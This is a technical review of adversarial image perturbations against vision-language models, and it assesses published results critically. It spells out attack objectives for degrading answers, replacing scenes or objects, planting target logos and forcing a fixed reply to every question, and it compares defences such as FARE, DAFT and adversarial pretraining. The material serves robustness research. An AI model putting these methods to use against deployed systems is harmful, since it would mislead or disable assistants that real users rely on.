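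| POPE (is a given object present?) | 85.55% | 73.13% | 58.97% |
| ScienceQA | 71.59% | 68.77% | 64.75% |

For the first row, Cui and colleagues compared LLaVA's caption with all the human captions in the dataset and checked whether the closest one belonged to the same image. At 8/255, this score fell by 64% of its clean value, while the VQA-v2 score fell by 18% and the ScienceQA score by only 4%.

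Guessing explains part of the difference. A caption of the wrong scene will almost never match the right image by luck, but POPE asks yes-or-no questions, and guessing gets about half of them right. LLaVA's 58.97% on POPE at the larger budget is therefore only about nine points above guessing, which means it has lost about three quarters of its original lead.

On ScienceQA, at 51/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 71.59% to 64.75%, while the vision encoder's accuracy on the same images fell from 42.92% to 0.92%. The encoder's accuracy is for a different task, picking out the image's caption from among those of the other images. A score near zero on that task doesn't mean that the embedding has lost the content of the picture, so these results don't show that LLaVA coped with an encoder that had stopped working.

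The encoder's accuracy under attack is a poor guide to how much LLaVA can still get from the image. The same study also tested the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for a small change that is just enough to put a wrong label ahead of the right one. On VQA-v2, the stronger version of CW lowered the encoder's accuracy to 0.04%, but LLaVA still scored 75.16%, about three points below its score on clean images. PGD at 51/255 left the encoder with a higher accuracy, 6.56%, but lowered LLaVA's score to 51.22%.

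### Two reasons why answers survive

Cui and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model may still answer correctly. The question may concern something the attack didn't target. For example, if the perturbation pushes the embedding away from "a photo of a sheep", the model may fail to identify the sheep but still recognize that it is daytime. The model may also be able to answer without the image, using the wording of the question or extra text in the prompt.

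To test whether the subject of the question matters, they compared how much accuracy LLaVA lost on different types of VQA-v2 question at 8/255. Accuracy fell most on questions that begin with "What", such as those about the animal, the room or a colour, and much less on questions that begin with "Is", "Has" or "Can", which they say usually concern side details of the image. In one example, LLaVA no longer gave the right colour for a plane but could still answer whether the photo was taken at sunset.

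This is suggestive, but questions that begin with "Is" or "Can" are also mostly yes-or-no questions, which are the easiest to guess. Either reason could explain the smaller losses.

To test the effect of text, Cui and colleagues returned to the task of naming the main object and added a one-sentence description of the correct object to the prompt. At 8/255, the description raised LLaVA's accuracy under PGD from 48.25% to 73.62%. Under a stronger variant of PGD at 51/255, it raised BLIP-2's accuracy from 2.37% to 98.43%, slightly above the 97.67% that BLIP-2 scored with the description and clean images. As Cui and colleagues conclude, BLIP-2 was probably taking the answer from the description rather than the image.

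So text can replace the image, but this doesn't show how much it did so on ScienceQA. Cui and colleagues believe that the text of those questions is often sufficient. What would settle the matter is LLaVA's ScienceQA accuracy with no image at all, which isn't among their main results. The attack cost LLaVA 6.84 points, and the meaning of that loss depends on the missing number:

share of the image's benefit lost = (clean − attacked) / (clean − without image).

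If LLaVA could score 62% without images, the images added 9.59 points to its accuracy and the attack removed 71% of that gain. If it could score only 40% without them, the attack removed 22% of the gain. The same published figures could therefore mean that the attack made the images nearly useless or that the model is fairly robust. I would not cite the ScienceQA result as evidence of robustness without knowing which is closer to the truth.

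### QAVA and questions the attacker doesn't know

If answers survive because the attack was aimed at something else, an attacker can try to target every question. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to make a model answer any question about an image wrongly. The new answers only have to be wrong and needn't fit any other image.

The attack is aimed at the connecting module of models such as InstructBLIP, which reads the question together with the image and passes on only the features it extracts. With C for the output of this module and q₁ to q_N for N questions, the attacker's objective is, up to a constant,

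maximise ‖C(x + δ, q₁) − C(x, q₁)‖² + … + ‖C(x + δ, q_N) − C(x, q_N)‖².

This resembles the embedding attack on Bard, but it works at a later stage of the model. The questions are picked at random from VQA-v2 and usually make no sense for the image. For example, a photograph of a little girl might be paired with "What type of pizza is that?"

Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP on 32 images with 50 questions each, at ε = 8/255.

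| Attack | VQA score over all 50 questions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.00 |
| Ordinary attack through one of the image's questions | 57.07 |
| Ordinary attack through all 50 questions | 42.41 |
| QAVA with 10 random questions | 44.85 |

The ordinary attack targets the probability of the model's answer. Even with just one question, it lowered the score over all 50 by 21 points, so the damage spread to questions the attacker had not used. QAVA did nearly as well as an attacker who knew every question in advance. The number of random questions it used hardly mattered, since a single one gave a score of 45.70. With the ordinary objective, one random question gave 62.81, so most of the improvement came from attacking the connecting module.

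The same method also made captions much worse, although the attack used no captions. On a larger set of images, InstructBLIP's CIDEr score (multiplied by 100) fell from 160.5 to 16.9. The model was asked for a short caption, so CIDEr's length penalty is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

Yes-or-no questions also held up better against QAVA, even though its objective doesn't target any particular object. The score on these questions fell from 94.29 to 73.83, while the score on questions with other kinds of answer, excluding numbers, fell from 66.98 to 22.11. Guessing therefore probably accounts for a good part of the pattern that Cui and colleagues found.

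Both studies also attacked the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP with 20 rounds of PGD at 8/255. Its score on VQA-v2 questions fell by 26% from its clean value in Cui and colleagues' test and by 37% under QAVA. The studies used different images and had different clean scores (76.07 and 67.87), so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of changing the objective.

QAVA was less effective on models with a different design. Zhang, Xie and colleagues took images made on InstructBLIP and tried them on LLaVA, which has a different encoder and a simpler connecting layer. LLaVA's VQA score fell from 78.32 to between 64 and 67, even with a standard method for improving transfer. Its CIDEr score for captioning fell only from 116.9 to between 80 and 87, whereas the score for MiniGPT-4, which is built much more like InstructBLIP, fell from 89.7 to between 13 and 18.

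### How often the target appears in each task

Neither of these studies used a targeted attack, so they don't show whether a chosen wrong object carries over from one task to another. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) gives examples in which a single perturbed image changes the caption, the label of a region and the detected object to the same wrong category. The examples don't show how often this happens, and they don't include VQA.

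Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, give rates for both captions and answers. Their attack, LoSA, places a visible logo on the picture and adjusts the logo's colours, position and size until a CLIP model assigns the picture to a chosen category, such as "elephant" or "umbrella". The attack isn't limited by ε. They applied it to pairs of ordinary and infrared images, then gave the altered images to six vision-language models, without further adjustment, and asked for captions and answers to questions.

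A judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked whether each reply described the target as part of the scene. Printed motifs were treated separately, so a caption about a man with an elephant on his shirt shouldn't count. The table shows the average rates over the six models.

| Images | Target in captions | Target in answers to object-recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.86% | 23.36% |
| Infrared | 41.11% | 47.26% |

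The target carried over to both tasks in a substantial minority of cases, and neither task was consistently more vulnerable. As with rule B for captions, a reply can meet this condition and still name the original object.

The damage to general questions was smaller. On ordinary images, the share of correct answers fell by an average of 4.6 points, ranging from 1.8 to 7.1 across models. The judge's quality score for captions, which runs from 0 to 100, fell by an average of 11.3 points. The scales differ, but the small loss on general questions fits the idea that an attack on one object leaves many other answers unchanged.

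A logo also covers part of the image, so some of the damage doesn't depend on its design. Zhang, Han and colleagues tested a random patch for comparison, and on ordinary images it lowered the caption score by an average of 6.7 points and the share of correct answers by 1.9. More than half of the loss in caption quality could therefore come from putting any patch on the image. The random patch lowered InstructBLIP's caption score by 11.7 points and the optimised logo lowered it by 14.6, while for LLaVA-1.5 the drops were 2.1 and 14.2.

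## Making a model answer questions meant for another image

An attack that makes a model report an elephant changes one fact in the model's output about an image. A more demanding test is to perturb a source image, A, until the model answers questions written for a target image, B, as it would if shown B.

Suppose A shows a tray of food and B shows a classroom where pupils have their hands up. About B, the model answers that there are four hands, that the place is a school and that the photo isn't recent. The attacker wants the same three answers about the perturbed tray of food. If M(x, q) is the model's answer to question q about image x, the attack succeeds on that question when

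M(A + δ, q) = M(B, q).

Xu and colleagues also made a model give chosen answers, but they computed a separate image for each question. Here one perturbation δ has to work for all of B's questions, and B determines the answers, so the attacker doesn't choose them one by one.

### Why one image can serve many questions

In the chain reply = g( f( E(x), c ) ), the picture affects the reply only through its features, E(x). If E(A + δ) were identical to E(B), the rest of the model would receive the same input for both pictures and give the same answer to any question, apart from random variation in wording. The attacker wouldn't need to know the questions, because the calculation of δ uses only the two pictures as input.

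Real attacks bring the features close without making them identical, so only some of the model's answers fit image B. The result also depends on which features the attacker matches. LLaVA's language model receives 576 patch vectors, while many attacks match a single vector that summarises the whole picture. Two pictures could have nearly the same summary vector but contain different numbers of chairs. Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Replace-then-Perturb* that an attack on the summary can make a model name a new object but still answer incorrectly when asked how that object relates to the rest of the scene.

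The argument also holds for models such as InstructBLIP, whose connecting module also takes the question as input, because that module receives the image only as the encoder's features. But an attacker who matches the module's output for one question has no guarantee that the attack will work for another. Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem with QAVA.

### Mimic and Fool

Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, ran the second-image test on N2NMN, one of the two question-answering models that Xu and colleagues had attacked. They also tested two captioning models, Show and Tell and Show, Attend and Tell. Each model took its image features from a different pretrained classifier. For every target image B, the software looked for an image x that minimised

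‖f(x) − f(B)‖² / d,

where f is the classifier part that supplies the features and d is the number of features. The search started from an image of zeros, which is black, and ran for 1,000 or 2,000 rounds. It used neither the questions nor the rest of the model.

There was no perturbation budget, so the software could in principle have reproduced B, a perfect solution that would have proved nothing. Instead, the finished images look like noise, and their structural similarity to B averaged less than 0.001, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. Chaturvedi and Garain's explanation is that such classifiers discard much of the spatial information in a picture, so very different images can have almost the same features.

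The targets were 1,000 COCO photographs, with 5,208 questions from VQA-v2. For 1,707 of the questions, N2NMN gave the same answer about the black image as about the photograph. A black image contains no information about the photograph, so these matches must have come from a language prior or from coincidence, and Chaturvedi and Garain excluded those questions. For 3,049 of the other 3,501 questions, N2NMN gave the same answer about the finished image as about the target photograph, a success rate of 87.1%.

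Without this control, the rate could have been as high as 91.3%, if all 1,707 answers had stayed the same after the attack. The difference is small because the attack was strong. An attack that had no effect would have scored 33% without the control and 0% with it.

In the printed examples, N2NMN answered "4" when asked how many hands were in one photograph, "school" when asked about the place, and "no" when asked whether the photo was recent. For the black image, it answered "1", "kitchen" and "yes". For one noisy image, it gave the same three answers as for the photograph.

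An average over questions doesn't show how often a single image produces the right answer to every question. About 3.5 questions remained per photograph, so if the failures were spread at random, only about 62% of the noisy images would have matched B on all of them. The true share may be higher, because failures probably cluster on the images whose features the software matched badly.

For the captioning models, an attack counted as a success only if the caption was identical to the model's caption of B. This happened for 74.0% of the images with Show and Tell and 81.0% with Show, Attend and Tell. Chaturvedi and Garain describe the failed captions as very similar to the target captions, with BLEU-1 scores of about 0.60 and 0.64. BLEU-1 measures overlap in single words, and some overlap would occur anyway because captions of unrelated photographs share words such as "a", "man" and "sitting".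 Scoring unrelated pairs would show how much of the overlap to expect without an attack.

### The natural-looking version

A person would notice a noisy image at once, even if it fooled a model. Chaturvedi and Garain's other version, One Image Many Outputs, starts from an ordinary photograph of food in a container and perturbs it separately for each target. They kept the changes small by running fewer rounds with smaller steps, and again set no fixed ε.

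| Model | Success means | Noisy version | Natural-looking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | identical caption | 74.0% | 56.9% |
| Show, Attend and Tell | identical caption | 81.0% | 50.3% |
| N2NMN | same answer | 87.1% | 72.8% |

They repeated the control with the food photograph in place of the black image, and it removed 1,713 questions, almost the same number as before. The model was therefore about as likely to give B's answer by accident when shown an unrelated photograph as when shown a black image.

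The perturbations were not especially small. Their peak signal-to-noise ratios, between 23.8 and 27.6 decibels, correspond to typical changes of about 11 to 17 levels out of 255. This is similar to the attacks at 16/255 in other studies, although individual pixels could change by more.

For comparison, Chaturvedi and Garain ran Xu and colleagues' attack on the same food photograph. It forced the wanted answer every time, with a typical change of only about 5 levels, but it needed a new image and about 9 seconds for every question. One Image Many Outputs took about 37 seconds per target image, however many questions there were. Using one image for all the questions required about twice the visible change and lowered the success rate by 27 percentage points. Chaturvedi and Garain say the attack on a single question needs less noise because it can exploit weaknesses in the whole model and can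 stop as soon as the wanted answer appears.

The natural-looking images worked only on the model whose features they matched. When Show, Attend and Tell captioned the 1,000 images made for Show and Tell, it produced 15 different captions, all suitable for the food photograph. When Show and Tell captioned the 1,000 images made for Show, Attend and Tell, it produced 82 different captions, and only 32 images got one that didn't suit the food. So a high success rate in this test doesn't mean that the attack would transfer to another model. Even on the intended model, success fell when Chaturvedi and Garain used the classifier's original weights instead of the ones adjusted while training the captioning model.

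An encoder that discards no information does not prevent the attack, because the two images' features only have to be similar enough for the rest of the network to produce the same output. Chaturvedi and Garain attacked i-RevNet, an image classifier whose features determine the input image exactly, so two different images can never have identical features. The attack made it give a photograph the class of a different target image in 86 of 100 cases when no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels, and in all 100 when the limit was 10 levels.

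### Questions that both images answer alike

The control in *Mimic and Fool* works for any source image. Before the attack, the researcher asks the model every question about both clean images and sets aside the questions that get the same answer. Then

informative rate = (remaining questions that get B's answer after the attack) / (all remaining questions).

In an invented case with 100 questions, the model gives the same answer for both clean images on 40 of them. After the attack, 70 answers match B's, including those 40. The match rate is 70%, but it was already 40% before the attack. Of the 60 informative questions, where the clean answers differ, only 30 changed to B's answer, so the informative rate is 50%.

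The researcher has to compare the answers question by question, because the totals alone can be misleading. Suppose the attack had changed 10 of the 40 shared answers and 70 answers still matched B's. Then the answers to 40 of the 60 informative questions would have changed to B's, for an informative rate of 67%.

This control is weaker for yes-or-no questions. If the two clean images get different answers, one is yes and the other is no, so any switch away from A's answer matches B's. A perturbation that only made the model answer at random would match B on about half of these questions. If 40 of the 60 informative questions were yes-or-no, random answers would produce about 20 successes and an informative rate of 33%.

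All three questions that Chaturvedi and Garain print for the natural-looking version are yes-or-no questions. The 72.8% rate may therefore include answers that changed for reasons unrelated to B. Separate rates for yes-or-no and open questions would help, as would a further control in which the researcher perturbs A towards a third picture and counts how often the answers happen to match B's.

### The model's own answer and the correct answer

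Chaturvedi and Garain compared N2NMN's answers about the attacked image with its own answers about B. Those answers were often wrong, as the model's accuracy on a VQA-v2 test set was 61.72%. If B shows three zebras but the model counts two, the attack succeeds only if the model also answers "two" for the attacked image.

The model's answers about B are a better standard than the correct answers for testing whether the perturbed image has taken B's place. If the features matched perfectly, the model would give the same answers as it does for B, mistakes included. Against the correct answers, this perfect attack would score only about 62% on N2NMN, and it would score higher on a more accurate model despite working equally well on both. The correct answers matter when the attacker wants to convince a user of particular facts about B, because any mistake the model makes about B would then work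 against that goal.

Current models also vary their answers from one run to the next. Asking the same questions about the clean image B twice gives a rough ceiling on the attack's success rate. If the two sets of answers agree 90% of the time, an attack that matches B on 85% of the questions is close to complete success. If a judge model decides which answers agree, its errors affect both the ceiling and the success rate.

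### Three aims with different scores

Researchers also describe attacks as working across many questions even when the attacks don't aim to replace the whole scene. In the invented example below, the source image shows an apple beside four books on a desk, and the target for the whole scene is a beach with a ball.

| Question | Clean source | Whole scene replaced | One object replaced | One fixed response |
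|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the round object? | an apple | a beach ball | a baseball | I can't help with that. |
| How many books are there? | four | none | four | I can't help with that. |
| Is this indoors? | yes | no | yes | I can't help with that. |

The informative rate measures how often an attack replaces the whole scene. An attack on one object needs two rates, one for answers that should change and one for answers that should stay the same. When the attack aims to produce a fixed response, the researcher counts how often that response appears on questions that were not used in the attack. These aims conflict, so if the model still counts four books, that is evidence of success for an attack meant to change only the apple but evidence of failure for one meant to replace the whole scene with the beach.

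### Replacing one object

Jang and colleagues create a target image that differs from the original in one object. For a photograph with a stop sign, one model finds and masks the sign, and another fills the gap with a 50 mph sign. The attack then perturbs the original photograph until its patch vectors resemble those of the edited one. *Mimic and Fool* also matches the features of a second image, but here the two images are mostly the same. The full method also pushes the vectors away from those of the original photograph and applies random rotations, flips and resizing during the search.

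The test set has 100 images and 1,001 questions. Changing the object should change the answers to 499 of the questions and leave the other 502 answers the same. For the 499 questions, a reply succeeds if it is at least as similar to the answer for the edited photograph as to the answer for the original. Jang and colleagues chose these reference answers by majority vote among five models.

The rule is lenient because a reply can pass without resembling either answer, and a tie counts as a success. With BLEU as the similarity measure, a reply that shares no words with either answer scores zero against both and passes. On LLaVA-1.5 at 16/255, the success rate was 76.8% with BLEU but 63.5% with BGE-M3, a model that compares the meanings of texts. An older attack, which pulls the image's summary vector towards the name of the new object, succeeded 60.7% of the time with BLEU and 43.1% with BGE-M3.

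With BGE-M3, the full method's success rate rose from 33.7% at 4/255 to 48.3% at 8/255, but only from 63.5% at 16/255 to 66.9% at 64/255. Some of these successes probably weren't caused by the attack. The weakest method in the comparison scored 23.2% at 4/255, and the results don't include a score for clean images, which would show how much of that is accidental.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much the choice of reference answers matters. Under attack, 64.7% of LLaVA-1.5's replies were at least as close to the edited photograph when measured against its own answers, compared with 54.8% when measured against GPT-4o's. Accuracy accounts for only part of the gap, because GPT-4o is sometimes wrong and also words its answers differently.

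The evidence that other answers stayed the same is much weaker. For the 502 questions whose answers should not change, Jang and colleagues found almost identical similarity scores across methods, and they report only how the methods ranked. The full method's average rank on these questions was slightly worse than that of a simpler search using the same edited photographs (1.29 against 1.24, where 1 is best), though it was clearly better on the questions whose answers should change (1.28 against 1.50). The full method may have disturbed the rest of the scene a little more, but rankings can't show how many correct answers any of the methods changed.

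*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports separate rates for the two requirements. For each photograph from GQA, a question-answering dataset, the researchers chose one question to attack and had GPT-4o write a false answer. They paired that question with an unrelated one that the model should still answer correctly. For example, the attack might have to change the model's answer about the colour of a car without changing its answer about whether there are any small birds or dogs.

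Their attack works through the Q-Former, a connecting module that condenses a picture into 32 vectors. The attack pushes these vectors towards the false answer. One version, IPGA-R, picks the three vectors most similar to the false answer and penalises changes to the other 29. The table gives the results for IPGA-R at ε = 8/255. The last column is a lower limit calculated from the other two.

| Model | False answer given | Unrelated question answered correctly | Both, at least |
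|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 83.29% | 85.16% | 68.45% |
| InstructBLIP | 85.82% | 86.01% | 71.83% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.85% | 74.18% | 41.03% |
| LLaVA | 65.45% | 76.71% | 42.16% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 52.39% | 83.44% | 35.83% |
| OpenAI GPT (100 images) | 22% | 92% | 14% |
| Google Gemini (100 images) | 12% | 96% | 8% |

Chain of Attack made BLIP-2 give the false answer almost as often (81.63%), but left only 60.94% of the unrelated answers correct. Measuring only the forced answers would have made the two attacks look nearly equal.

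Cao and colleagues computed the images for the open models on the victim's own vision encoder, although they call these attacks black-box. The low rates for GPT and Gemini better indicate what an attacker without access to the model could do. On Gemini, three older attacks produced the false answer for 7% or 8% of the images. Because different methods gave such similar results, Gemini may give some of these false answers without any attack, in which case the 12% is only a few images above the rate without an attack.

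The accuracy on unrelated questions also needs a clean baseline. If LLaVA-NeXT normally answers 84% of them correctly, then an accuracy of 83.44% under attack means almost no harm, but if it normally answers 95% correctly, the attack reduced its number of correct answers by more than a tenth.

A single unrelated question per image can also miss changes elsewhere in the scene. In one printed example, the attack changes the colour of a car. The scoring rule counts the unrelated content as preserved because LLaVA correctly says for both versions of the picture that there are no small birds or dogs, even though it calls the large bird beside the car a crane in one reply and an ostrich in the other.

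### One response to every question

The attack in *Attention Hijacking* requires much less understanding of the picture, because the target response is the same for every question. The researchers tested five target responses, from "None." to a 17-word apology, and counted a reply as a success only if it matched the target character for character. For each of 100 images, they tried the question used in the attack, five rephrasings of it and five questions taken from other images.

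An ordinary white-box attack on the likelihood of the response tends to fail when the question changes. The researchers traced this to attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. In the failed cases, the response depended more on the words of the question. They therefore added a penalty to the attack whenever average attention to the image tokens is less than 1.5 times average attention to the question's tokens.

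The table shows how often the fixed response appeared at ε = 16/255, averaged over the five responses. The ordinary attack is PGD on the likelihood of the response.

| Model | Ordinary attack, same question | Ordinary attack, unrelated questions | *Attention Hijacking*, same question | *Attention Hijacking*, rephrased | *Attention Hijacking*, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 23.8% | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
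| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% | 3.5% | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 1.6% | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4% | 29.6% | 98.0% | 89.0% | 64.5% |

On InternVL-2.5, the ordinary attack works nearly as well as the new one on the original question but barely works on unrelated questions. A separate run on the same model supports the explanation about attention. Removing the penalty lowered the success rate on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%, while the rate on the original question stayed at 100%.

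These images make the model disregard the question, so the high rates aren't evidence of scene replacement. But a fixed response can look like scene replacement if most of the questions are yes-or-no. In another experiment, the researchers forced the reply "No, there is nothing in the image" on questions about whether particular objects were present. A judge model marked 95.6% of the replies to questions not used in the attack as wrong, compared with 22% for clean images. If B were a picture without any of those objects, the same replies would all have matched B's answers. Dropping questions with the same answer for A and B wouldn't reveal the problem, because every question to which A's answer was yes would still count as a success. A researcher can detect a fixed response by balancing the informative questions so that B's answer is yes for half of them and no for the other half. A constant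 "no" then scores 50% and misses every question whose answer should become yes.

### Replacing the whole scene on newer models

N2NMN chose its answers from a fixed list, and its image features came from a classifier. There is much less evidence that the whole-scene attack works on models that write free text. The supplement to *Chain of Attack* includes an experiment with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA on TextVQA, whose questions are about text in the image. The attack moves each image towards a target picture and its caption, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

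LLaVA's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 33.0%. It fell to 42.0% under the picture-matching version of AttackVLM and only to 66.0% under the attack from the Bard study. These figures measure the loss of correct answers about the source image, not whether the new answers fitted the target. For most images the new answers probably didn't fit, since hardly any of this model's captions had received the top score for resembling the target text.

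Xie and colleagues also show two examples with more than one question each, and label both successful. In one, the source is a close-up of a large marine animal and the target is a black and white cat on a park bench. LLaVA describes the perturbed image as a blue and white cat lying on a bed. When LLaVA is asked whether the animal could be a marine creature, its answer mentions a cat with a blue background and describes the features as more like those of a land animal.

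The animal has changed to match the target, but the rest of the scene hasn't. If the questions had been "What animal is this?", "What colour is it?" and "What is it on?", only the first answer would have matched the target. The blue may be left over from the water in the source image.

The other example uses a clean image of an ostrich on a savannah and a target image of a black dog sniffing the ground in a park. LLaVA describes the attacked image as a dog walking or running through a grassy field. Asked "Where is the dog?", it answers that the dog is in a field, whereas it correctly replied that there was no dog in the clean image. This is closer to the target, but the question assumes there is a dog, which makes the wanted answer easier to get.

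Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test on a more recent model, a white-box attack on Qwen3-VL. They resized each target image to the resolution of its source, so that every visual token of the source had a counterpart at the same position in the target. Three attack methods at five budgets produced 7,035 perturbed images. They asked the model four questions about each image, each separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the replies.

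Even for a single object, at 4/255 Qwen3-VL met the strict rule, which combines three of the questions, less than half as often as it simply confirmed the target. All the questions are about which object the picture shows or how to describe it, and none are about the number of things in the target image, their colours or the background. Zhang and colleagues could use the same perturbed images to test for the whole scene, by writing questions for each target and leaving out those with the same answer for the clean source image.

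## Robustness of open models and of defences

When a model's weights are public, researchers can attack it without using a surrogate model. They can also change the model and test whether it becomes harder to attack. Many of these tests use the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and follow the same white-box protocol.

### The white-box protocol

The protocol covers two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, and two question-answering datasets, VQAv2 and TextVQA. The attack is untargeted. Researchers compare scores on clean and attacked images, using CIDEr (multiplied by 100) for captions and VQA accuracy for answers. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use a staged attack with these steps:

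1. Pick 500 random images from each dataset.
2. Run a cheap attack on every image. This is 100 rounds of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, in half-precision arithmetic. It makes a correct caption or answer less likely, and the researchers use several correct captions or answers for each image.
3. Set aside the images whose score has already fallen below a threshold.
4. Attack the remaining images again in single precision, which takes more computation but gives more accurate gradients.

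The staged attack finds many failures that a single attack misses. At ε = 8/255, LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder scored 26.3% on VQAv2 after a single attack against one correct answer, but 0% after the staged attack. The single attack had probably often moved the model from one accepted answer to another, much as a captioning model can switch to another correct caption.

### Training the encoder on attacked images

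The most common defence is adversarial training, which perturbs each training image to make the encoder fail, then adjusts the encoder's weights so that it processes the perturbed image correctly. Training an encoder this way from scratch takes a lot of compute, so TeCoA and FARE, the two best-known methods, only fine-tune an existing CLIP encoder, normally on ImageNet.

TeCoA uses labels. It turns each ImageNet category into a short text such as "a photo of a dog", and trains the encoder so that a perturbed image's vector is closer to the text for its own category than to the others. FARE uses no labels. It trains the new encoder E to give the perturbed image nearly the same vector that the original encoder E₀ gives the clean one:

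minimise over E the largest value of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖² that any permitted δ can produce.

FARE keeps its encoder's vectors close to those of the original encoder, so the new encoder can replace the one in LLaVA without retraining the language model. TeCoA does not have this constraint, so LLaVA works less well with TeCoA's vectors.

A newer method, DAFT, adds captions to FARE. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, argue that category labels contain too little information for captioning and VQA. They keep FARE's distance and add the term

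max( cos(E(x + δ), T(wrong caption)) − cos(E(x + δ), T(right caption)) + 0.2, 0 ),

where T is CLIP's text encoder. This term is zero once the right caption is closer to the image than the wrong one by at least 0.2. The wrong caption is always the most similar one among the other images in the same training batch. When the researchers used the least similar caption instead, the encoder had almost no robustness, presumably because the task was too easy to teach it anything.

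The table shows how LLaVA scored with each encoder under a staged attack on 1,000 items per dataset, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Each cell gives the clean score, then the score under attack.

| Encoder | COCO (CIDEr) | Flickr30k (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (%) | TextVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 121.6 / 4.1 | 83.2 / 2.1 | 76.7 / 1.5 | 45.3 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 90.9 / 32.9 | 38.6 / 8.8 | 61.4 / 30.7 | 17.0 / 6.2 |
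| FARE | 107.8 / 45.2 | 57.7 / 16.1 | 67.6 / 33.0 | 26.4 / 9.4 |
| DAFT | 105.3 / 48.1 | 56.3 / 17.3 | 66.7 / 34.5 | 25.2 / 8.7 |

All three defences help a lot under attack but make the model worse on ordinary images. The drop is largest on TextVQA, where LLaVA loses about two fifths of its clean accuracy with FARE and more than three fifths with TeCoA. Reading text in a picture depends on fine detail, and an encoder trained to be less sensitive to small pixel changes may lose some of that detail.

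DAFT's advantage over FARE is small. It is 1.5 points on VQAv2, and FARE is slightly ahead on TextVQA. The result also depends on tuning. At 2/255, DAFT's average caption score was 41.5, against 39.2 for FARE, but it fell to 38.3 when the researchers gave the FARE term a fifth of its usual weight. But DAFT also scored higher than FARE on most datasets when they repeated the test with OpenFlamingo, so the improvement is probably real.

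The scores don't show what kind of mistakes remain. In one example at 2/255, the picture shows a construction crane lifting a piece of concrete. LLaVA described this correctly with DAFT, but reported a giraffe in front of a building with FARE and a man in camouflage on a lawn mower with undefended CLIP. CIDEr gives both wrong captions low scores, although only the giraffe obviously resembles a crane in shape.

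### Why published tables don't match

Three papers report FARE's scores in LLaVA under a staged attack at 8/255. In the third, *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) warn that their random sample differs from the one in earlier work, so their results are not directly comparable with those already published. The table gives the clean and attacked scores from all three papers.

| Paper | Attacked items per dataset | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
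|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | 500 | 106.8 / 30.4 | 62.6 / 16.4 | 66.4 / 20.7 | 26.2 / 4.2 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | 107.8 / 28.3 | 57.7 / 9.3 | 67.6 / 22.4 | 26.4 / 5.3 |
| Malik and colleagues | 500 | 108.7 / 17.9 | 66.4 / 8.2 | 67.1 / 19.1 | 31.0 / 5.7 |

The clean COCO scores are within two points of one another, but the attacked ones range from 17.9 to 30.4.

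Chance alone could explain the differences on VQAv2. With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 20%, the measured accuracy will usually fall between about 16.5% and 23.5%. CIDEr weights words using a set of reference captions. If those captions come from the sampled images, a different sample also changes how the software scores each caption.

The encoders also differed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues retrained FARE and TeCoA on COCO so that all the methods had the same training images. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE on ImageNet at 336×336 pixels instead of the original 224×224. These changes may affect the scores more than the choice of test images does, but nobody can separate the two effects using the published scores alone.

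Comparing scores from different papers can therefore exaggerate an improvement. The best model in *Double Visual Defense* scored 81.3 on attacked COCO images. That is 51 points above FARE in the same paper, but 63 points above the FARE score from Malik and colleagues. Only the first comparison uses the same sample for both models. Within *Double Visual Defense*, the clean scores come from the full datasets and the attacked scores from 500 items, so a small part of any drop between them could be due to the different samples.

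### Adversarial training from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the main weakness of TeCoA and FARE was fine-tuning on ImageNet, which is small and narrow compared with CLIP's original training data. So they trained a new CLIP encoder from scratch on perturbed images, using about 5.8 billion training samples from the web. The perturbations are designed to make an image match the wrong caption, and the encoder learns to match it to the right one anyway. To reduce computation, most of the training used 112 by 112 pixel images and two-step attacks. The last stage used 336 by 336 pixel images, four-step attacks and a budget of 8/255.

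ΔLLaVA is LLaVA with this encoder. Δ²LLaVA adds adversarial instruction tuning, the other half of the "double" defence. While LLaVA learns to answer questions and follow instructions, each image is perturbed to make the model predict the wrong next word, and the model learns to predict the right one. The table gives scores on clean images and on images attacked at 8/255, using the version of Δ²LLaVA trained at that budget.

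| Model | COCO (CIDEr) | Flickr30k (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (%) | TextVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 / 2.6 | 78.8 / 1.1 | 71.5 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 0.0 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 94.0 / 25.0 | 50.9 / 14.9 | 61.8 / 22.4 | 19.5 / 5.1 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 / 30.4 | 62.6 / 16.4 | 66.4 / 20.7 | 26.2 / 4.2 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 44.6 | 74.8 / 41.1 | 42.7 / 17.7 |
| Δ²LLaVA | 108.6 / 81.3 | 66.0 / 45.0 | 69.5 / 52.4 | 38.2 / 22.5 |

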